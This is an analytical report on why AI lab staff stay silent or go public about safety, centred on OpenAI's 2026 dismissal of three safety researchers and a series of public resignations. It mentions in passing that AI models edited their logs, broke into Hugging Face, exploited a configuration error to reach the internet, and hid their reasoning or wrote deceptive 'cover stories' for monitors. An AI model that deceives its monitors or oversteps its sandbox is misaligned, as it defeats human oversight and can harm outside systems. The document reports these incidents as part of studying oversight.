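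AIWI has also set up an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers barriers to speaking up and includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to filter out impostors. AIWI plans to publish the results, but the respondents will be self-selected, unlike the randomly selected employees Miceli and Near studied in the 1980s.

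*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. This is weak evidence about the leading labs. It is unclear how many people the agency surveyed or how it recruited them, and "AI workers" is a much broader group than lab researchers. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so the 82% could include people who stayed quiet about an exaggerated product demonstration. The figure is also close to the 85% that Milliken and colleagues found among MBA students in ordinary companies, so taken at face value, the two surveys don't suggest that AI workers are unusually silent.

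Journalists have found that many AI lab employees worry privately about the risks. After Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly in September 2026, one employee wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times report based on interviews with a dozen employees across several labs, described employees discussing the risks in encrypted chats and at private dinners. According to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026), Axios reported in November, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models.

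These accounts mostly describe staff staying silent in public, and they aren't evidence that staff hide their fears from management. Six of the people in the September report said that some employees were urging top executives to pause development. But an executive can hear the general worry many times without receiving the specific finding about the logs.

### Shares, mission and colleagues

Lab employees have some reasons for silence that most office workers don't. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI staff have contracts that let the company dismiss them at any time, and that a dismissed employee could lose lucrative future payouts. It adds that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The pressure from equity may be strongest shortly before a stock market listing, and employees who have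 already sold their shares have much less to lose.

Loyalty to a mission might also lead researchers to hold back warnings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. He said this publicly, in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, so he isn't an example of silence. (Palisade recruited through its own contacts, and had released 12 of its 22 interviews.) But a colleague with the same reason for staying might let a small problem pass to save her influence for a bigger one, and might keep judging problems too small to raise until the model is released. Hirschman expected loyalty to have the opposite effect, because people who care about an organisation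 have more reason to try to improve it before they leave. Both effects seem plausible.

A researcher may also stay silent because she expects her memo to work and thinks the resulting delay would help a less careful rival. She might be right about the rival. But if researchers at every lab think this way, leaders at every lab will hear fewer warnings and look more confident than their staff are.

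Friendships also seem to affect how researchers raise concerns, judging by the 2003 interviews. When safety researchers work beside the people building the product, they can mention a problem over lunch, before anyone has set a launch date. They also know whose bonus or promotion depends on that date. OpenAI's decision to put its safety teams under research could therefore make researchers more likely to warn colleagues informally but less willing to object formally. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

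### Reasons to expect less silence at AI labs

Lab researchers are scarce and well paid. Someone who could get an offer from a competitor within a week has less to fear from dismissal than most of the employees in these studies, unless she believes the whole industry would blacklist her. Savings from high pay make it easier to leave, but unvested shares make it harder.

Arguing is also part of a lab researcher's job. AIWI acknowledges that research and engineering depend on discussion and that staff routinely escalate concerns internally. An OpenAI spokesperson told Computer Weekly that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to the company's anonymous integrity hotline. A researcher who reports a strange test result is doing her job, unlike an advertising employee who questions her boss's competence.

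But some safety findings do reflect on a boss's competence. "The model edits its logs" is a technical result, while "we cut the testing time and missed this" also criticizes whoever cut it. Labs may be very good at discussing technical results but no better than other companies at hearing that kind of criticism. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes a study that points in this direction. The engineers knew about the risks, but workplace culture kept them from acting. The study didn't focus on the leading labs, and the researchers still plan to test the finding with a larger survey.

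Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that employees may tell an independent reviewer about compliance problems they haven't shared with upper management. They also list self-censorship as an obstacle to such reviews, since an employee who fears her manager may not trust a reviewer the company pays.

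## What happened when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026?

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them say the company objected to how they dealt with outside safety groups. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information and denies dismissing them for raising concerns. The public evidence doesn't establish who is right, but it does show that helping an outside reviewer can easily look like leaking.

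### A warning about hidden reasoning

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe their work in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter they published after their dismissal. Korbak, who had worked at Anthropic, studied monitorability. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, tested whether models were misaligned. Wang, who had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

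In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that AI companies should preserve people's ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors.

OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, made this harder. A conventional language model passes information through a series of layers, writes one token (a word or part of a word), and starts again. Understanding AI explains that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one so the model can do more thinking before it writes each token. A model with 100 layers, looped twice, might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory. But a looped model needs fewer tokens, which are the only part of its reasoning that people can read.

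OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in its documentation for Astra. In one independent test, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. Looping may explain only part of this, since more capable models also tend to write down less of their reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The researchers were more worried about later models, which might loop many more times.

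Their warning reached senior people at OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal that AI companies avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

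This warning reached Pachocki, and he agreed with much of it. He wrote publicly that monitorability was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". But an executive can agree and still not want to give up a cheaper, more capable design while competitors remain free to use it.

### METR, Signal and a leak

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let METR conduct a limited investigation. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress, who cited The New York Times. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the executives understood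 the warning and decided that the schedule mattered more.

OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, who ran research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property away from outside groups, while Korbak argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI made Korbak its technical point of contact for the investigation. METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the agents' logs.

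Greenblatt was now helping with an investigation OpenAI had approved while also campaigning against designs the company regarded as secret. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni says that after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the internal proposal, he gave Greenblatt a version with company secrets removed.

On September 1, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in Korbak, Wang and Balesni, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. By Balesni's account, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him.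 Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear.

The researchers and Greenblatt all deny being The Information's source. The three also wrote that the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. This is a reasonable argument for believing them, because news that a rival has a more powerful design may encourage others to copy it, and Pachocki also feared such a race. But it isn't proof, since someone else with the same worries might have hoped that publicity would stop the design.

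About a week after the phone inspections, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as October 1. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals that day, at first without names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The researchers say they hadn't told the media, so someone else apparently leaked the news.

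### What each side has said

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said he received nothing in writing, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The three describe different reasons for their dismissals:

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer | OpenAI's public comment on the point |
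|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the rules as they then stood | It hadn't approved Signal, but this wasn't the only reason for the firings |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He had permission, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
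| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access and didn't remove it when she asked | It had no problem with the access itself |

OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had violated its policies more than once, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report republished by KJZZ. The company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information they mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke.

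The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. This doesn't directly contradict the company, because "mishandled" covers more than leaking. An employee who copies a confidential document to her own phone may have mishandled it even if nobody else reads it. In their letter, the researchers also describe permission from managers and support from senior staff, but they don't include any messages that would confirm this.

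The deleted messages might have cleared the researchers or confirmed OpenAI's suspicions, so their loss makes the case harder for both sides. Korbak calls the disappearing-message setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and people who handle secrets have good reason not to keep old conversations on their phones. A security team may reasonably be suspicious, since a leaker would want the same setting, but it is weak evidence if it is common. Suppose an employee has a 10% chance of being a leaker, and 90% of leakers and 60% of innocent safety researchers use disappearing messages. Finding the setting on her phone raises the chance that she leaked from 10% to only about 14%.

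Wang says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's inbox so she could help with recruiting. Nearly a year before the dismissals, she asked the company to remove the access, but it didn't. Her mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own, and in September she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes, asked again to have the access removed, and didn't share what she had read. OpenAI has said the access itself was no problem, which is puzzling because Wang says it was the only reason she was given for her dismissal. The company may have objected to something she did with an email, but it hasn't said so.

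The board-level memo is the least clear part of the dispute. In their letter, the three researchers mention rumours that one of them had improperly shared such a memo, and they say OpenAI never raised this with them. The rumours aren't evidence against them. Nobody has publicly identified the memo, though readers may think of Balesni's proposal, which he had discussed with a board member.

### The letter and the reply

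The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, to preserve monitorability, and to let staff speak openly with outside safety groups. They also asked for written rules for those conversations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", but did not ask for their jobs back.

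On October 7, an OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. The researchers posted the letter on X the next day. Balesni had apparently raised the first of these issues before he left. He later wrote that, in his last week, he asked colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Sam Altman had already promised much more. Nobody had a good answer, according to his post, which is quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

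OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on October 9. Their statement, reproduced by Financial Express, said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said they generally kept employment matters private, were "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also promised details of new contracts with outside assessors, and OpenAI signed four such agreements in November.

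The two sides agreed less than the word "strongly" suggests. The researchers had written that OpenAI and its competitors shouldn't pursue developments that further reduce monitorability while they still rely on it for safety. OpenAI answered that preserving monitorability needs "an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". A company can support such a commitment and keep building less monitorable models until its competitors sign up. OpenAI also didn't tell employees in its public reply what they may discuss with outsiders, or how.

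### Were they fired for their warnings?

Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for raising concerns about monitorability. According to the Associated Press, Balesni wrote that the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Some circumstances are suspicious. All three had pushed for stronger safety measures, the Hugging Face report had embarrassed OpenAI a few weeks earlier, and the company gave them different explanations without putting any in writing.

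But OpenAI had tolerated a lot of open criticism. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow AI development. (Wang had coined the petition's term for this, "pacing".) In a social media post quoted by thezvi, Korbak had written, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was happy to be allowed to say so. If OpenAI dismissed people for criticism alone, it would have had to dismiss hundreds. The company might still have singled out three who had more influence than most, or lost patience with them after the summer's bad publicity.

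OpenAI could also have dismissed innocent people by mistake, with no intent to punish anyone for a warning. After the Journal's detailed report on October 22, Balesni wrote that part of him wished the explanation was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

The best evidence on whether the dismissals were retaliation would be a comparison with other employees. OpenAI's investigators interviewed more people than the three the company is known to have dismissed. If some of the others were less critical of the company and kept their jobs despite also discussing sensitive work with outsiders over Signal, retaliation would look much more likely. OpenAI's account would be more convincing if it treated everyone who broke the same rule the same way. OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison, and outsiders can't make one.

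### When collaboration looks like a leak

Suppose an employee helping with an outside investigation sends the evaluator this message:

"I don't think training explains the drop in monitorability. I'd look at the model's design."

The message could save the evaluator weeks of work on the wrong question. The employee might think it harmless because it contains no code or technical details. But a security officer could point out that it tells an outsider that the company has changed its model's design and that the change has an important effect. Whether the message is collaboration or a leak depends on what the company has allowed the employee to discuss.

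OpenAI's rules on sharing confidential information with outside evaluators seem to have been unsettled in the summer of 2026. The researchers wrote that the company was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, while OpenAI says they violated "clear policies". Both could be true if OpenAI had clear general rules on confidential information but hadn't worked out how they applied to an evaluator it had invited in.

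Greenblatt's two roles made this harder. An OpenAI employee could be allowed to discuss the agents' logs with him but not the design of the model that produced them, though an investigator might reasonably ask about both. Removing secrets from a document doesn't fully solve the problem either, because readers can sometimes infer them. If OpenAI employees propose that companies agree not to build a certain kind of model, an informed reader may guess that OpenAI is considering building one.

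OpenAI has good reasons to protect such information. A new design can be very valuable to a competitor. The Free Press Journal reported that a few weeks before the dismissals became public, authorities had arrested a Saudi national on suspicion of bugging sensitive discussions in an OpenAI meeting room. Secrecy can also serve safety, because someone who fears a race to build unmonitorable models shouldn't want instructions for building them to spread. Leopold Aschenbrenner had complained in an earlier memo to OpenAI's board that the company didn't protect its secrets well enough.

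A written rule would remove some of the ambiguity. In October, Anthropic announced that METR's staff would get access similar to that of its own employees. It said employees should share information with them, except in categories such as "model architectures", which it considered especially likely to leak. Under that rule, the person who wrote the message about the model's design would at least have known that she needed to check before sending it.

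A clear rule can still forbid a conversation that would improve safety. The dispute at OpenAI was about architecture, so a ban on discussing architecture would keep evaluators from learning about one of the researchers' main worries. But an employee who knows about the ban can argue for an exception, and is less likely to learn of the limit only when she is dismissed.

### Why colleagues can't check the reason

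Like outsiders, employees who stayed at OpenAI can't easily tell whether the company retaliated, but they have more to lose if they guess wrong. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had fired people for criticising it would have strong incentives not to admit it. OpenAI would probably deny retaliation whether or not it had retaliated, so employees can learn very little from its denial. As thezvi notes, OpenAI's support for the letter's recommendations is weak evidence for the same reason.

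OpenAI can't easily fix this by publishing its findings, because that could expose the three researchers to further accusations, invite a lawsuit or reveal the information it was trying to protect. Aschenbrenner's case may also have discouraged the company from being specific. He said OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, and thezvi argues that this made the company look worse.

An employee who doesn't know why OpenAI dismissed her colleagues has to guess the reason. It might have been criticising Astra, helping METR, using Signal or failing to give up access to an inbox. The cautious response is to avoid all of these, including the ones OpenAI says it encourages. She may also stop asking whether a conversation is allowed, because asking would draw attention to her contacts.

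Wang worries that employees will now be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Korbak says the three have heard from former colleagues who say they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. This is secondhand evidence from people in a dispute with the company, and it doesn't show how many employees feel this way. Soon after the dismissals, thezvi observed that OpenAI's staff hadn't commented publicly. Staff may have been afraid, but they may also have believed their employer or not known what had happened.

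Congress may be able to find out more. On October 29, twenty House Democrats, including Representative Greg Casar, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. Constantin reports that they asked what information the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or speaking with safety groups. Democrats were then in the minority and could only request answers. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats take control of the House on January 3, 2027, and gain the power to issue subpoenas.

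## When do researchers turn to public channels, and which do they choose?

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 published their letter after losing their jobs. Other researchers have gone public while still employed or as they resigned, and some have talked to reporters anonymously. An older dispute at Microsoft went from a refused internal memo to public disclosure, but most of the best-known cases of 2026 did not follow that sequence.

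### Shane Jones and the image generator

In November 2023, Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3. He found that harmless prompts could produce harmful pictures, according to *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024). When Jones typed only "car accident", the tool sometimes added a sexualised image of a woman. Other pictures showed violence or underage drinking.

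Jones reported his findings to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and the executives in charge of the tool, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Microsoft advised him to take them to OpenAI, and he did. He then posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. (O'Brien dates the post to December, while Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* dates it to January.) By Jones's account, a manager told him that Microsoft's legal team demanded he delete the post, and he reluctantly did.

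He then wrote to US senators in January 2024 and met Senate staff in February. He also approached the attorney general of Washington, Microsoft's home state. On March 6, he wrote to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. He also posted the FTC letter on LinkedIn, according to WHDH.

Jones said he had repeatedly urged Microsoft for three months to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. Microsoft refused. That was a lot to ask, and Microsoft may have thought better filters would be enough. But Jones also objected that Microsoft marketed the tool as safe for children, which it could have stopped doing without withdrawing the tool. He added that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems. If so, sending him to OpenAI was of limited use, because the safeguards were missing from Microsoft's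 tool.

Microsoft thanked Jones for his work and said it had recommended its internal reporting channels to him. The FTC confirmed only that it had received his letter. CNBC, which broke the story, generated similar images itself, according to Windows Central. Two days after the letters, CNBC reported that Microsoft had started blocking some of the prompts, but others still produced disturbing pictures.

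The timing suggests that publicity achieved something three months of internal reports hadn't. But the letters and the news story came out on the same day, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft was responding to the regulator, its board or the press, or was already preparing the new filters. Copilot Designer was also already public, so a reporter could check Jones's claim by entering the same prompts. Many AI safety researchers lack that advantage because reporters can't test an unreleased model.

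### Zoë Hitzig and advertising in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on February 9, 2026, over the introduction of ads in ChatGPT. She had spent two years guiding safety policies and helping shape how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

Hitzig wrote in a guest essay for The New York Times that she didn't consider advertising wrong in itself, but she worried about the private things people had told ChatGPT, such as medical fears and relationship problems. If OpenAI built an advertising business on this "archive of human candor", it would have a reason to influence users in ways nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent, Scripps News reported. She also didn't trust the company to keep its promises, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust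 her former employer*.

Hitzig objected to OpenAI's decision to introduce advertising, but press accounts of her essay don't mention a memo or proposal that the company turned down. She may well have argued internally against advertising, since her work touched on pricing. Her concern would have been hard to put into the kind of memo that labs act on, because she was predicting how a business incentive would gradually change the company, and no test could confirm or refute that prediction in advance.

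OpenAI had already made its decision when the essay appeared, so she could only hope to influence what it did next. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* called her warning valid but doubted that anyone was hearing it. OpenAI didn't respond when Scripps News asked for comment, and reporters at the time didn't link the essay to any change in the company's plans.

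Two other departures made the news that week. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it was difficult to ensure an organisation's principles guided its actions. Gizmodo contrasted Hitzig's specific warning with his vague one. Tech Brew (2026) reported that an OpenAI employee left soon after she had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about its safeguards against child exploitation. She had made a specific objection inside the company, but the timing doesn't show why she left.

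### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a long thread on X. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped the stakes. He believed Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to build the technology first because they expected any rival to be less careful.

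Coxon objected to the overall direction of both companies. His published account doesn't mention any request that Anthropic refused. In a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times, he said that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had increased his fears, but that leaving was "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped".

An internal memo probably wouldn't have helped him, because no manager at Anthropic can end a race between several companies. Memos are better suited to problems a manager can fix, such as a model having permission to edit its logs.

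Posts by an Anthropic researcher who resigned reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Two senior colleagues at Anthropic supported him publicly without resigning. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that employees' concern increased with seniority. Julie Steele at OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind also spoke out that week.

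Members of Congress called for investigations. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman quickly agreed.

Coxon's posts may have contributed to this, but other explanations are at least as good. The summer's break-ins had already given Congress a reason to act, and Amodei had signed an open letter about the pace of AI development in July. Altman wrote that the subject had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for several weeks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026). Coxon perhaps influenced the timing of the executives' statements more than their content, but that is a guess.

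### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI about three weeks later. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*.

In an essay published by The Atlantic on October 3, Robinson wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer worked as its models became more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that he wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also wanted new science to make sure that much more capable models will choose safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds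 them.

His complaint was about culture. In the long passages quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he doesn't mention a specific request that OpenAI refused. According to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, which relays a Business Insider report, he said he could have stayed and fought for major changes to staffing and culture, but his team was so busy developing and testing models that it had very little time for them. Changes can stall this way without anyone refusing a proposal. He concluded that companies also needed pressure from outside.

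Robinson told the journalist Ezra Klein in an interview that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while it continued to train and deploy them, Infobae reported. He had led the writing of many of those warnings. They reached the public, but like an internal memo, they didn't oblige the company to do anything.

OpenAI rejected his description and said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. It had some evidence for this, having paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to Infobae, and just shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions came before the essay, so it can't have caused them. Robinson could reply that the pause began only after a system had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, which is the kind of trial and error he was criticising. That seems fair, although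 nuclear operators also learn from incidents.

Robinson hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to handle the attention. Some critics have accused departing researchers of coordinating their resignations to encourage government intervention. The researchers deny this, and Robinson said the decision to speak was entirely his own. The hire suggests that a resignation essay can take more money and planning than a junior researcher could manage, though it has little bearing on whether his claims are true.

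### A letter that a chief executive could sign

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Infobae. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause.

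An Anthropic employee took little risk by signing a letter that the chief executive had also signed. The number of signatures also gave people at other companies some protection, because an AI lab can't easily fire hundreds of researchers. But the text had to be acceptable to everyone from a worried engineer to the head of a company about to sell shares to the public. A letter like that can't easily criticise a particular launch or describe what went wrong in a particular test.

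The signers had good reason to write to a government, because no single lab had the authority to grant what they wanted. Many executives share their fears, but a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. The Irish Times reported that companies also feared an agreement among themselves could raise antitrust concerns.

According to Nolan, OpenAI later told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. This was consistent with the letter, whose signers had asked only for the means to slow down later. The letter might have influenced Amodei and Altman when they endorsed a coordinated slowdown in September. But Amodei had signed it, so he may equally have held this view already in July.

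### Staff organising and video testimony

Nine people told The New York Times that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met after the attack on Hugging Face to discuss what to do. Two days after Coxon's posts, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. By then, some employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

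Staff at AI labs have leverage, as OpenAI's employees showed when they helped bring Altman back in 2023. But those employees agreed on one simple demand, and many stood to lose money if they failed. A campaign for slower development would ask employees to risk the value of their shares, and they would first have to agree on how much to slow down. The early reports on the coalition describe its plans, so they can't show whether it works.

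Palisade Research's video interviews let people explain their views at greater length and under their own names. Neel Nanda, for example, could explain why he stays at Google DeepMind despite his fears, which a petition would have no room for. But speakers who want to keep their jobs can't reveal confidential test results, so the interviews are better suited to opinions than to findings. There is no public evidence that the interviews have changed a company's decision.

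### More than two dozen anonymous sources

The Axios report of November 24, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), came closer to disclosing safety findings. In it, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of them said the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

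The sources disagreed about what to do. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a strong objection because the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

An employee who described an unreleased model under her own name would probably break a confidentiality rule. Anonymity made this disclosure possible, but it also made the claims hard to assess. Readers don't know which models wrote the cover stories, how often, or in what tests, or which sources saw the results themselves. Two dozen people are also weak evidence of what "many employees" believe. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them, 25 sources would be one in 400, and some of Mills's sources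 worked elsewhere.

An anonymous source can also bring suspicion on colleagues, since a company may question several employees to find one leaker, as OpenAI did after the September report about Astra.

Politicians responded quickly to the Axios report. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. In premarket trading that morning, Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price for the first time. The report may have contributed, but so could important news from Nvidia the day before, which Casar also mentioned.

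OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. OpenAI had already described stricter requirements on November 18, six days before the report, so they weren't a response to it. Neither company promised to stop releasing new models.

### What sets off a disclosure

A refused request explains Jones's decision well. It also partly explains Jan Leike's resignation thread. According to Lawfare, he complained in it that his team lacked computing power. Hitzig, Coxon and Robinson haven't publicly described such a refusal.

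A public incident is the best-supported trigger for the disclosures of late 2026. Coxon cited the Hugging Face attack, Robinson pointed to OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue in testing, and employees of three labs met because of the incident. An incident can frighten people who were only uneasy before, and it gives them public evidence to cite. In June, a researcher would have needed confidential evidence to argue publicly that AI agents might escape their tests, but by August she could quote OpenAI's own report.

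People also seem more willing to speak once a colleague has done so. Hubinger and Marks were replying directly to Coxon, and Robinson wrote that he was "joining a parade of former colleagues". The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this kind of behaviour in 1978. Suppose five researchers share the same fear. The first will speak regardless, the second will speak after one colleague has, the third after two, and so on, so all five speak. But if the second researcher waits for two colleagues instead of one, only the first speaks, even though the group's opinions have not changed. A sudden wave of statements may therefore reveal fears that people had held for months. But some of those who spoke in September might have done so without Coxon, because they had all seen the same incidents.

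These cases less clearly show researchers going public as their time to influence a decision runs out. The sources for the Axios report spoke while the companies were still debating whether to release their strongest models. However, Jones was complaining about a product already in use, and Hitzig left after OpenAI had decided to introduce advertising. Researchers may be reluctant to go public just before a decision because they still hope to win the argument internally.

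The evidence is weakest that researchers go public because they lost the person or team that handled their concern. OpenAI reportedly split up its Preparedness team about two months before Robinson resigned. He had helped write the framework that the team applied, but he blamed the company's pace and culture, not the reorganisation. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team after he had resigned. Jones is probably the best example, since Microsoft referred him to another company instead of assigning someone to take charge of the problem.

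These triggers come only from people who spoke publicly, so they can't be used to predict who will speak next. Thousands of employees learned about the Hugging Face attack and kept working. Infobae counted at least 14 senior departures from OpenAI in 2026, but a departure alone doesn't show that the person was worried about safety.

### What each route can carry

The public routes differ in how much detail they allow and in who could suffer for using them.

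| Route | What it conveys well | What it tends to leave out | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published letters to a regulator and the board | A detailed finding and a specific request | A deadline that anyone has to meet | An employee who still works there |
| Resignation essay | One person's full argument | Confidential evidence | The author, who has given up the job and any influence inside |
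| Mass open letter | Proof that many people share a view | Anything the signers disagree about | All the signers, but each only slightly |
| Recorded interview | A named person's reasoning | Internal test results | The speaker |
| Anonymous talk with a reporter | Facts about unreleased models | Details that would let outsiders check them | The source, and colleagues who come under suspicion |

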